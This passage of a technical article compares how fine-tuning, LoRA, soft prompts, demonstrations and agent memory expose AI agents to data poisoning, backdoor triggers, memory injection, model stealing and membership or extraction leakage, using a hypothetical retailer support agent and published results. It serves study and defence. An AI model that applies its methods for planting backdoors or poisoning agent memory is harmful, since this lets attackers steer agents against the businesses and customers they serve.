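# Adapting AI agents without retraining the base model: exposure to poisoning and data leakage

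## What is frozen, what is added, and what can an attacker do?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The program sends the model text, uses the reply to choose and run a tool (a database lookup, say, or a refund form), and includes the tool's result in the next text it sends. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe agents as this kind of loop in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. The model usually comes from a specialist developer that trained it on a very large body of text for general use. Before anyone adapts it to a particular task, it is called the base model.

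A business that wants an agent for its own work can broadly either change the base model or leave it alone and change what goes into it. The choice affects two security problems, poisoning and leakage. In poisoning, an attacker plants material in whatever the agent learns from or looks up in order to steer it. In leakage, the agent's output may reveal private records from the adaptation data.

### Weights, prompts and a support agent

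A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion of them. Given a text, the calculation produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability that a model with weights θ gives to a reply y after a text x is usually written P_θ(y | x). Developers set the weights by training, and the weights then stay the same for every user and every conversation until somebody trains the model again.

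The text x is the prompt. It holds everything specific to the moment: the developer's instructions, the user's message, documents the program has fetched, and results from tools. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for 10 to 100 worked examples. Later models take far longer prompts. Even a large context window is not lasting memory, because its contents do not carry over to later sessions by themselves (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). The surrounding program has to save them and put them back.

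Suppose a retailer wants to adapt an agent to answer customer complaints, using several thousand resolved tickets. Each ticket pairs a customer's message with the reply that closed the case. In one, the refund ticket, a fraudster mentioned an odd, made-up product name and talked a hurried employee into a refund without the usual checks, so the saved ticket pairs that name with an unconditional refund. In another, the address ticket, a customer who had moved to get away from a former partner gave her new address to receive a replacement product. The adaptation method determines where each ticket ends up.

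### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning continues the training that produced the base model, this time on the company's own examples. For each ticket the procedure computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

minimise over θ: Σ −log P_θ(y | x)

The sum runs over all tickets, where x is the customer's message and y is the reply, and θ starts from its pretrained values. The result is a complete second model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that for GPT-3 this meant a 350-gigabyte file for each task.

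The tuned model does not store either ticket as text. Training on each ticket slightly changed billions of weights, which the other tickets also changed, and no index records which weights the refund ticket affected. The company can delete the original tickets from its training files, but doing so does not change the tuned weights.

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, to avoid storing a whole model per task. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA takes such a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, keeps it fixed, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is very small. For an input x the layer then computes

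h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the addition does nothing at first. Training then adjusts only A and B to lower the same loss as before. One 12,288-by-12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have fewer than 100,000 in total. By using that rank and adapting only two kinds of matrix in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

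With LoRA, the base model's weights W₀ can stay unchanged on disk, but the agent computes every token with W₀ + BA, because W₀x + BAx equals (W₀ + BA)x. Operators can also add BA into W₀ once and store the sum, which avoids any slowdown, and *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes this merging as the ordinary step before use. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. Hu and colleagues add that as the rank rises, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning in what it can express. For questions about what training data can do to an agent, LoRA therefore belongs with weight tuning.

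Both tickets have changed the values in A and B, and again nobody can read their influence off the numbers. Unlike in full fine-tuning, these changes are in a small separate file, at least until someone merges it into the base model. Removing that file removes the influence of both tickets, but also everything useful the agent learned from the several thousand others.

### Adding something beside frozen weights

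The remaining methods change the input and leave all the base model's weights unchanged, both in storage and when the model runs.

A model cannot calculate with words directly. Its first step turns each token into a list of numbers, an embedding vector, by looking it up in a fixed table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of that sequence and trained them. These vectors, p, are the soft prompt. Ordinary prompt writing has to choose from the table's entries, whereas the numbers in a soft prompt can take any value. The loss is the one that fine-tuning uses, and only the thing to adjust has changed:

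minimise over p: Σ −log P_θ(y | [p; x]), with θ fixed

The brackets mean that p is placed before x. The largest model that Lester and colleagues tuned, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights, and a five-vector soft prompt for it has 20,480 numbers. They also looked up the real tokens nearest to their trained vectors. When training started from the names of the possible answers, those names tended to remain among the nearest tokens, but the researchers could not otherwise interpret the prompts.

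Prefix tuning is similar to using a soft prompt, but it supplies trained vectors to every layer of the model instead of only the first (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*). It therefore has more numbers to adjust, around 250,000 in Li and Liang's task of describing data tables in words, or about 0.1% of the model. Since one frozen model can serve many prefixes, they suggested training a separate prefix for each user on that user's data alone, so that one person's records never mix with another's.

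With either method, the refund ticket and the address ticket are both used in training and both affect p. After training, all that remains of them is their effect on thousands of numbers in a very small file. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that soft prompts fit closely to the model they were tuned on, so the file is of little use with any other model.

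In-context learning involves no training. A developer writes a few solved examples, or demonstrations, into the prompt ahead of the new question, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues showed with GPT-3 that this could work well on many language tasks and sometimes came close to fine-tuned models. The retailer would use perhaps twenty tickets as demonstrations and leave out the rest. The refund ticket affects the agent only if it is one of the twenty, in which case it appears word for word in every prompt. If the address ticket is chosen, the customer's new address is likewise included in the prompt for every conversation the agent has with anyone.

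An episodic memory lifts the limit of twenty by storing records outside the model and fetching only those that seem to fit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, set out the mechanism formally. After a task the agent has a trajectory, the sequence of what it observed and did, and some feedback on how the task went. The agent condenses the two into a short record E and files it in the memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. When a new input x arrives, a search selects the relevant records M(x), and the program joins them to the input:

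y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here y is the agent's output and π_θ is the model, whose weights θ never change. The search often compares embeddings, so a complaint about a late parcel brings up earlier complaints about late parcels. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent fetched three records at each step. They distinguish offline memory, which a developer fills once from a fixed dataset and then closes, from online memory, which the agent keeps adding to while it works.

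The word "episodic" comes from psychology, and Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list five properties that an agent's episodic memory should have: records last for the long term, the agent can reason about them explicitly, a single exposure is enough to create one, each concerns a particular event, and each keeps the context of that event. They argued that existing methods had only some of these properties. An agent can use an event in its prompt after one exposure but does not retain it, while fine-tuning lasts but requires more than one exposure. Many agent memories also hold condensed lessons about how to do a task, which psychologists would call procedural memory. Calling these memories episodic is common, and harmless as long as one remembers that a "record" may be a rewritten version of what happened.

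In the memory, each of the two tickets becomes a separate entry. The refund entry is not used until a message resembles it, when it is added to the prompt as plain text, as an example of how the company handled such a case. The address may be in its entry or may have been dropped when the ticket was condensed. Even if it was dropped, it can survive elsewhere, since Lin and colleagues warn that a single item may leave traces in raw conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and audit records.

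The methods differ as much in who has access to the added material as in where it sits.

| Method | What the company holds | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A complete new set of weights | Suppliers of training examples; whoever runs the training | Holders of the file, as numbers; users only through the agent's answers |
| LoRA | Small matrices in a separate file, or merged into the weights | The same people, and publishers of ready-made LoRA files | The same people |
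| Soft prompt or prefix | A very small file of trained vectors | Suppliers of training examples, whoever runs the training, and publishers of ready-made prompts | Holders of the file, as numbers without evident meaning; users through the answers |
| Demonstrations | Plain text in the agent's prompt | The developer who picks them, and the people who wrote the originals | The developer; the model's host at every call; users who get the agent to repeat its prompt |
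| Episodic memory | Text records in a database, with an index | The developer; in the online form also the agent, and through it anyone whose messages or web pages it records | Database staff; the model's host and the current user, for the records that the search fetches |

### Kinds of poisoning and leakage

Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "poisoning attack" for interference with a model's training. By that definition, nobody could poison a set of demonstrations or a memory, since neither involves training. They classify corrupting a database that a model searches as indirect prompt injection, discussed below. Research on agent memory uses the word "poisoning" more broadly, as Lin and colleagues do. A comparison across methods needs this broader sense, in which poisoning means planting data that an agent will learn from or retrieve, in order to change what it does.

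A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. The refund ticket is an attempt to plant one, with the made-up product name as the trigger. An agent with a working backdoor answers ordinary customers normally, so a company that tests it on ordinary questions won't notice the backdoor. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the standard method in *Last One Standing*. They copied some of the adaptation examples, put a rare word at the start of each copy, replaced its correct label with one they had chosen, and added the copies to the clean data. They then measured accuracy on clean test inputs, which should stay high if the backdoor is to go unnoticed, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that received the attacker's label.

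Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable because researchers define an attempt differently. Lin and colleagues cite InjecMEM, an attack on agent memory that succeeded 76.6% of the time when counting only cases where the search had retrieved the planted record, but 35.6% of the time when success required both retrieval and the intended effect. Zhao and colleagues use the same term for the share of safety tests an agent fails after filling its memory with harmless tasks, where no attacker has planted anything.

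Leakage comes in two main forms. In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate record and wants to know whether it was in the adaptation data. The usual test measures the model's loss on that record, because models tend to give records from their adaptation data a higher probability, and hence a lower loss, than similar records they were not adapted on. Wen and colleagues used this test on both tuned models and demonstrations. The attacker learns only a yes or no, but if the former partner can guess roughly what the customer wrote, a yes confirms that the customer dealt with this retailer.

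Extraction recovers the content itself, in her case the street and house number. An attacker may try to get it from tuned weights by supplying the beginning of a record and letting the model complete it. If the content is in a prompt, the attacker can sometimes ask the agent to repeat the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues describe both attacks. The main formal protection against leakage is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system outputs.

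### Who the attacker is

The fraudster who wrote the refund ticket can supply adaptation data to a support agent by submitting a complaint form. In many other machine-learning settings, supplying data takes more effort, such as buying an expired website that a dataset still links to. Whether the refund ticket is used depends on how examples are selected. A company that tunes on every resolved ticket includes it automatically, while a developer who chooses twenty demonstrations by hand may well read them first.

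Other attackers can only send messages and read the replies, sometimes with probabilities attached, and know nothing else about the system. Wen and colleagues assumed this level of access for their membership tests. Against a tuned model, a soft prompt or a fixed set of demonstrations, these attackers can try to extract information but can't plant anything that persists. An online memory may also let them plant content, because the agent may save the conversation and consult it when serving someone else. Lin and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, which placed lasting malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary messages alone.

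An attacker may also control something the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document or the output of a tool, without ever contacting the agent. This is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, so a sentence on a product page can take effect as if the developer had written it. Without a memory, the effect normally ends with the session, but an agent that has one may store what it read, and the attack then becomes poisoning in the broad sense.

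Companies download base models, LoRA files and soft prompts made by strangers, and a publisher can build in a backdoor before the retailer has loaded any tickets. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which such backdoors survived further fine-tuning by the model's new owner. A frozen base model keeps any backdoor its publisher built in. The publisher also knows every weight, which gives it far more information than an attacker who can only send queries.

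The last party is the provider that hosts the model, which can see private data without attacking anything. Training a soft prompt requires passing the examples forwards and backwards through the whole model, so the data and the model have to be on the same machine. Wang and colleagues observe that with a hosted model, either the customer hands over its data or the provider hands over its model, and that commercial services such as NVIDIA's NeMo have the customer hand over its data. Fine-tuning on a provider's servers exposes the tickets in the same way. Demonstrations and retrieved records go to the host as readable text each time the agent runs, including the address if it is among them. A retailer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers doesn't have to share this data with a provider, but it has to trust whoever published the weights.

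## Which adaptation method resists attack best when tested side by side?

Ranking these methods requires testing the same attacks on each, with the same models and data. Wen and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on LoRA, soft prompts and in-context learning. The ranking depended on the attack. Membership inference worked far better against in-context learning, while backdoors worked far better against LoRA and soft prompts. The base models were GPT-2 (124 million weights), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA (7 billion), all small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures are best treated as historical.

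### Three attacks on three methods

Every task in the study was classification, in which the model reads a text and names its category. The main dataset, DBPedia, has short encyclopedia entries in fourteen categories such as company, film and village. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how accurately a model classified with four demonstrations in its prompt, then adjusted the training of the other two methods until they were about as accurate. On DBPedia this took 300 training examples for LoRA and 800 for the soft prompt.

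In the membership test, the attacker flagged any text on which the model's loss was unusually low. A looser threshold catches more members (texts that were in the adaptation data) but also wrongly flags more non-members. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members caught) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged). At a false-positive rate of 1%, on DBPedia with GPT2-XL, the attack caught 52% of the demonstrations, 1.0% of LoRA's training examples and 1.1% of the soft prompt's. Flagging 1% of all texts at random would also catch about 1% of the members, so the attack was no better than guessing against LoRA and soft prompts. The other datasets and models showed a similar pattern.

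The 52% needs some care. Each in-context test had 4 members and 300 non-members, so on average the attacker flags

0.52 × 4 ≈ 2 members and 0.01 × 300 = 3 non-members.

Only about two in five of the accusations are correct. That is still a large gain on picking at random, which would be right 4 times in 304, or 1.3% of the time. The attack is more dangerous to a person whom somebody already suspects of being in the data. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a record is a member by the ratio of the two rates:

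odds after the flag = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

For demonstrations, the ratio is 52. If the former partner in the address case starts with even odds that the customer's ticket is in the prompt, a flag raises the odds to 52 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. LoRA's ratio is 1, so a flag doesn't change the odds. But a ticket left out of the prompt can't leak through it, and a developer who uses twenty of several thousand tickets as demonstrations leaves out nearly all of them.

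For the backdoor test, the researchers poisoned 10% to 75% of the training data for LoRA and soft prompts, and one, two or three of the four demonstrations. For both trained methods, the share of triggered test texts that received the attacker's label rose with the amount of poison, while accuracy on clean texts fell only slightly. With demonstrations, that share stayed near chance (about 7% for fourteen equally common categories), even when three of the four carried the trigger. Moving the poisoned demonstration from the end of the prompt to the start made little difference.

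Wen and colleagues suggest that a model given so few examples relies mostly on its earlier training. They point to work by Kandpal and colleagues, who put a backdoor into the base model and found that it still worked after in-context adaptation, without any poisoned demonstrations. The limited resistance therefore covered poison in the prompt but not in the base model. It also held against only one simple trigger, and later attacks designed for demonstrations are stronger. The fraudster's single refund ticket among several thousand would also be far below the lowest poisoning rate tested.

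The third attack was model stealing, in which an outsider copies the adapted model's behavior without access to its weights or prompt. The attacker sends the model many texts, records the labels it returns, and trains another model on those pairs. In this study, the attacker knew the target's base model and trained the copy with LoRA. Success was measured by agreement, the share of test texts on which the copy and target gave the same label, whether or not it was correct. About 1,000 queries were enough for over 80% agreement on DBPedia, whichever of the three methods had produced the target. The attacker could also use 2,000 inputs written by GPT-3.5 instead of real texts of the right kind. These usually worked almost as well, and on two datasets they sometimes worked better.

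Freezing the base model does not protect against this attack, which uses only answers that any customer can get. But agreeing on one of fourteen labels is much easier than reproducing an agent's conversations and tool calls. Some of the agreement probably came from both models being right, since the copies' accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as their agreement.

### Prompts against fine-tuning

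Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) compared demonstrations with fine-tuning in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2023, and also matched the methods by accuracy. For each of four datasets, they tried 1,000 prompts of four demonstrations on GPT2-XL and kept the 50 most accurate that shared no examples. They then looked for the number of training examples a fine-tuned model needed to reach about the same accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, fine-tuning on the whole training set was still less accurate than the best prompts, so they compared it with weaker ones.

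The attacker saw the probability the model gave the correct label. The table shows the share of members identified at three false-positive rates, first for prompts and then for fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Examples used for fine-tuning | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 512 | 22.2% / 0.1% | 43.3% / 1.1% | 66.1% / 10.5% |
| CB (sentence meaning) | 16 | 27.2% / 5.1% | 38.2% / 11.1% | 63.2% / 32.5% |
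| SST-2 (film reviews) | 5,536 | 13.7% / 0.2% | 22.5% / 1.8% | 40.2% / 16.7% |
| TREC (question types) | 32 | 1.9% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 2.3% | 22.1% / 25.8% |

Prompts leaked more in every cell except TREC at 10%. Individual results vary widely around the averages because an attacker facing four members can identify only zero, one, two, three or four of them.

The same paper proposes ensembling as a remedy. Instead of one prompt, the operator runs several, each with different demonstrations, and either averages their probabilities or takes a majority vote. Each record appears in only one prompt, so it has little effect on the final answer. With 50 prompts, the attack did little better than guessing on all four datasets, and the model's accuracy rose, from 73% to 82% on AGNews with averaging. Sixteen prompts already gave most of the protection, but they require sixteen runs of the model for each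 question. The operator can batch these runs but still has to pay for them. Duan and colleagues note that ensembling gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

### How much of the gap comes from the number of examples?

Each of four demonstrations influences the model more than each of 800 training examples does. Any method that relies on a few records might make those records easy to detect, wherever it stores them. Wen and colleagues gave this explanation, and found that the attack weakened when they increased the number of demonstrations from four to eight.

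The table above supports the view that much of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning comes from the number of examples used. At a 1% false positive rate, prompts leaked about 39 times as much as fine-tuning on AGNews and 12 times as much on SST-2, where fine-tuning used hundreds or thousands of examples. On CB and TREC, where it used 16 and 32, the ratios were about 3 and 2. Ensembling fits this explanation too, since fifty prompts of four examples each draw on 200 records. Four datasets are too few to settle the matter, though, and even on CB the sizes were unequal, with 4 examples for prompting and 16 for fine-tuning.

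The backdoor comparison has the same flaw in the other direction. LoRA training made five passes over 300 DBPedia examples, of which 10 per cent, or about 30, were poisoned. The prompts never included more than three poisoned demonstrations. We therefore can't tell whether prompts resist poisoning better than weights do or whether three poisoned examples are too few to plant a backdoor.

Comparing methods at equal accuracy still makes sense for a company, which wants an agent that works and will use as many examples as each method needs. The comparison shows which working system leaks more, but it does not show that putting a record in a prompt is inherently riskier than training on it.

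### Full fine-tuning and better attacks

Neither of these studies tested full fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues trained only the model's last layer and a small classifier on top. *PrivAuditor*, published by Zhu, Chen and colleagues in 2024, included full fine-tuning in a benchmark of seven attacks on a range of adaptation methods. They scored the attacks by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. These are their results for LLaMA 7B on a collection of corporate documents about climate policy, where the model's accuracy before adaptation was 49%.

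| Method | AUC, plain likelihood attack | AUC, strongest attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.562 | 0.635 | 66% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.574 | 0.648 | 67% |
| LoRA | 0.575 | 0.735 | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.882 | 68% |
| In-context learning | 0.922 | 0.922 | 53% |

In-context learning again leaks the most, followed closely by full fine-tuning, with LoRA well below both. Training only the attention parts of the top two layers, which resembles what Duan and colleagues did, gave 0.793, so their experiment probably understated how much full fine-tuning leaks. Full fine-tuning was also only a third of a percentage point more accurate than LoRA here.

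The in-context results are the least reliable in the table. Memory limits restricted that test to 10 texts, compared with 2,000 for the other methods, and the paper reports the same 0.922 for all seven attacks, even though they score texts in quite different ways. The prompted model was also much less accurate than the others, so the test didn't compare equally useful systems.

The ranking of the trained methods also depends on the base model. On OPT-6.7B, which is about the same size, using all 11,159 of the same documents gave an AUC of 0.751 for full fine-tuning, 0.747 for LoRA and 0.729 for soft prompts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training more parameters leaks more. This order fits their conclusion, but the differences on this model are too small to base a decision on. The number of documents mattered more. With a quarter of them, the AUC for full fine-tuning rose to 0.794, which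 again fits the idea that small training sets expose their members.

The benchmark also casts doubt on the reassuring 1% for LoRA. The 2023 attack looked at raw loss, which is low for members but also for any text that is ordinary and easy to predict. A better attack subtracts the score that the original, unadapted model gives the same text, so that what remains is mostly the effect of the adaptation. In the table this alone accounts for LoRA's rise from 0.575 to 0.735. At 1% false positives, the plain attack caught 5.7% of the members in this LoRA experiment and the improved one caught 19.9%. (The paper's column headings have the true- and false-positive rates the other way round, which would make a successful attack worse than guessing, so this reading assumes a slip.)

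Attacks on fine-tuned models have since improved. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of memorisation in short stretches of a text instead of averaging over the whole text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a low average score can conceal serious leakage of a few individual records. The 1% figure is therefore a lower limit on what trained methods leak. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses stronger attacks, but tests them on adaptations trained with differential privacy.

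### Newer models and text-only attackers

Both early studies gave the attacker label probabilities, which many commercial services do not return, but hiding them proved a poor defence. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that need only the model's text. One supplies the first few words of a candidate record and checks how closely the model's continuation matches the rest. Another repeatedly presents the record with a wrong label and counts the repetitions until the model accepts it, since a model with the right answer in its prompt takes more repetitions to change its answer. With a single demonstration, the second attack judged membership correctly more than 97% of the time on LLaMA for two datasets. Against GPT-3.5, the attacks reached about 80% accuracy on TREC. The risk fell with six demonstrations, and records in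 the middle of the prompt were often harder to detect than those at either end.

As models grow, prompts seem to leak less and trained adaptations more. Duan and colleagues found that prompts leaked less on GPT2-XL than on a version of GPT-2 about a thirteenth of its size. Zhu and colleagues found that trained adaptations leaked more as the OPT models grew, from 0.699 at 125 million weights to 0.767 at 6.7 billion for full fine-tuning. If both trends continued, the gap between the two methods would be narrower on today's models than it was in 2023, but the evidence for this is limited to a few data points on small models.

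Demonstrations are still detectable in much larger models. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 with twenty demonstrations. In half of the runs they replaced one demonstration with a record containing a long random string, then sent a question that would produce one label if the string was present and another if it was absent. The answers revealed whether the record was present every time, even when the prompt included protective instructions and a second model, GPT-5, checked the output for leaks. That filter stopped attempts to make the model recite its prompt, but it did not block the labels because they looked like ordinary answers. This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the exact string, and a customer's complaint is far less distinctive. The study did not test fine-tuned models, so it does not show how the danger to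 demonstrations now compares with the danger to tuned weights. Ensembling still helped in these tests, with larger ensembles leaking less even when the researchers added no random noise to the answers.

An agent that retrieves its examples by similarity loses the protection that a large collection gives each record. If a developer instead picks four demonstrations at random from thousands of records, a given record is rarely in the prompt when an attacker asks about it. A similarity search fetches records that resemble the question, so asking about a record brings it into the prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) exploits this by asking a question about a news article while supplying only its opening words. If the article is in the collection, the search can find it from the fragment,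 and the model answers a question that it otherwise could not.

The collection held about 11,000 examples, compared with 800 for the 2023 soft prompt. The attacker had only a paraphrase of each article and saw only the answers. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack still identified 27% of members on a 2-billion-weight Gemma model and 36% on a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, but it was weaker on a 7-billion-weight Gemma. It takes many queries, one for each opening fragment, although the first tenth of the fragments was enough to identify about 20% of members. Ensembling cut the share of members identified by up to a factor of five. The experiments retrieved one example at a time, and the signal would probably be somewhat weaker in an agent that retrieves several.

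In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), demonstrations did better than fine-tuning on a different privacy risk, which is whether a model keeps personal information to the setting in which somebody shared it. Fine-tuning on apparently harmless data with no privacy violations, including customer-support conversations, could make a model worse at this, and standard evaluations did not detect the change. Prompts with 32 to 256 demonstrations of very forward, eager assistance did not have that effect. A retailer that fine-tunes on its tickets may therefore keep the tickets fairly well hidden but still end up with an agent that is careless with what later customers tell it.

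## How much poisoned data does it take to control tuned weights or a prompt?

In their 2023 comparison, Wen and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training data for LoRA and soft prompts. At that rate, a fraudster would need several hundred bad tickets to influence a retailer's agent tuned on several thousand, and more as the retailer's training data grew. Later experiments found that the percentage hardly matters. An attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples, often fewer than a hundred, and adding clean data does little to reduce their effect.

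### How training ties a trigger to a reply

A toy model shows what the small weight changes of fine-tuning do to a trigger. Suppose the model turns a customer's message x into a list of numbers φ(x), each of which is 1 if some feature is present and 0 if not. One feature might be a complaint about lateness, and another the made-up product name from the refund ticket. The model scores each possible reply k by adding up the weights w_k of the features present, then converts the scores into probabilities p_k. A training step on a ticket whose desired reply is y changes the weights by

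Δw_k = η (1[k = y] − p_k) φ(x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and 1[k = y] is 1 for the desired reply and 0 for every other reply.

A base model would rarely grant an unconditional refund, so it might give that reply a probability of 0.01. The bracket is then 0.99, and the step strengthens the link between the refund and every feature of the message, including the product name. Many clean tickets also mention late parcels, and training on their replies moves the weight for that feature back towards normal. But no clean ticket contains the product name, so its entry in φ(x) is 0 for all of them and they don't change its weight, whether there are a thousand or a hundred thousand. Only poisoned tickets change that weight. Each one strengthens the link to the refund, but by almost nothing once the refund's probability nears 1.

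Real language models don't keep a separate weight for each feature, so training on clean data does disturb the link somewhat. The toy model still predicts the main experimental result fairly well.

### A near-constant number of examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

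Their fine-tuning runs are closer to the retailer's situation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a trigger followed the request. The training data combined ordinary instructions with two equal sets of harmful requests. Those with the trigger had compliant answers, and those without it had refusals. An attempt was a new harmful request with the trigger attached, and it succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the tuned model had complied. The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

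success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for a success rate of one half gives about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. On this curve, a hundred times as much data costs the attacker three more examples.

The curve is only a rough guide. A similar curve for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Those runs used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. Even 90 examples in 100,000 is only 0.09% of the data, about a hundredth of the lowest rate in the 2023 test. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, as the toy formula suggests. With 1,000 training examples, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90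 to 20.

The backdoors were also precise. Souly and colleagues trained one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. When the request contained a similar but incorrect trigger, the model refused 93% of the time.

A single refund ticket would therefore probably do nothing to a tuned model. Fifty might be enough, and the retailer could not rely on its growing archive to dilute them. But the behaviours planted in these experiments were simple. The fraudster wants something closer to making an agent carry out harmful actions in particular circumstances, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether that takes more examples.

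### Poisoning a whole task

An attacker can also do without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to make models insert a particular kind of word (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name) whenever they performed a chosen task. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones from twenty other tasks, then used LoRA to train twelve open models of 2 to 32 billion weights for six passes through the data. They tested the models on new instances of the target task and counted each as a success for the attacker if the output contained the attacker's word, or any word from the attacker's chosen category.

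The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all models and settings when the task was to write a poem from a title. Eleven of the twelve models exceeded 70% in their own most vulnerable setting, and Qwen-3-8B, a 2025 model, reached 91.5%. The planted content appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Larger models were not consistently safer. Average success was lower on two story-writing tasks, at 22.0% and 12.3%, where the inputs contained much more information.

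The clean data in this experiment contained no poems, so the ten poisoned examples were the models' only training on the target task, with no clean examples to counteract them. The task played the same role as the made-up product name in the toy model. A retailer's thousands of clean tickets all train the agent to answer complaints, so poison without a trigger should be less effective there. *PoisonForge* did not test that case, because its clean and target tasks never overlap.

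Mentioning a fixed word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, raised average success on the poem task from 26.0% to 57.7%. Models could also learn a category from a few members. In one setting, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the tuned models used an average of 39. A filter that searches the agent's output for words from known poisoned examples would therefore miss most of the years. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

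Full fine-tuning seemed far more resistant than LoRA, with an average attack success rate of 4.7% against 43.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in a small set of changes, while full fine-tuning dilutes it. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and the GPT-3.5 experiments show that a lower rate alone can greatly increase the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, so it is weak grounds for choosing full fine-tuning as a defence. Computing the training loss on the instruction as well as the reply reduced average success from 38.6% to 17.7%.

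### How a model picks up a pattern from its prompt

Demonstrations change no weights, so they need another explanation. A common one is that the model infers from the examples which task it faces and then answers accordingly. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, build on this view. If S is the set of demonstrations, x the new question and c a possible task, or concept, then

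P(y | S, x) = Σ P(y | c, x) P(c | S)

with the sum running over all concepts c. Two film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" make the concept of judging sentiment much more probable, and the model then applies it to the third review. Experiments suggest that the model represents the concept in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates and passes to the next.

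*ICLShield* (2025) describes a backdoor as a second concept, such as "label anything with this sentence in it negative", that competes with the real task. Each poisoned example makes the backdoor concept more plausible. Suppose that four of twelve reviews contain the same irrelevant sentence, and all four are negative. If the sentence had nothing to do with sentiment, and half of all reviews were negative, the chance of all four being negative would be 1 in 16. With six such reviews, it would be 1 in 64. The defence in *ICLShield* shifts the balance back towards the real task.

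The model repeats this inference each time it runs, so a poisoned demonstration takes effect on the next question without any training. Once the developer deletes the demonstration, later calls run on the unchanged weights, without the example.

### Attacks that succeed through demonstrations

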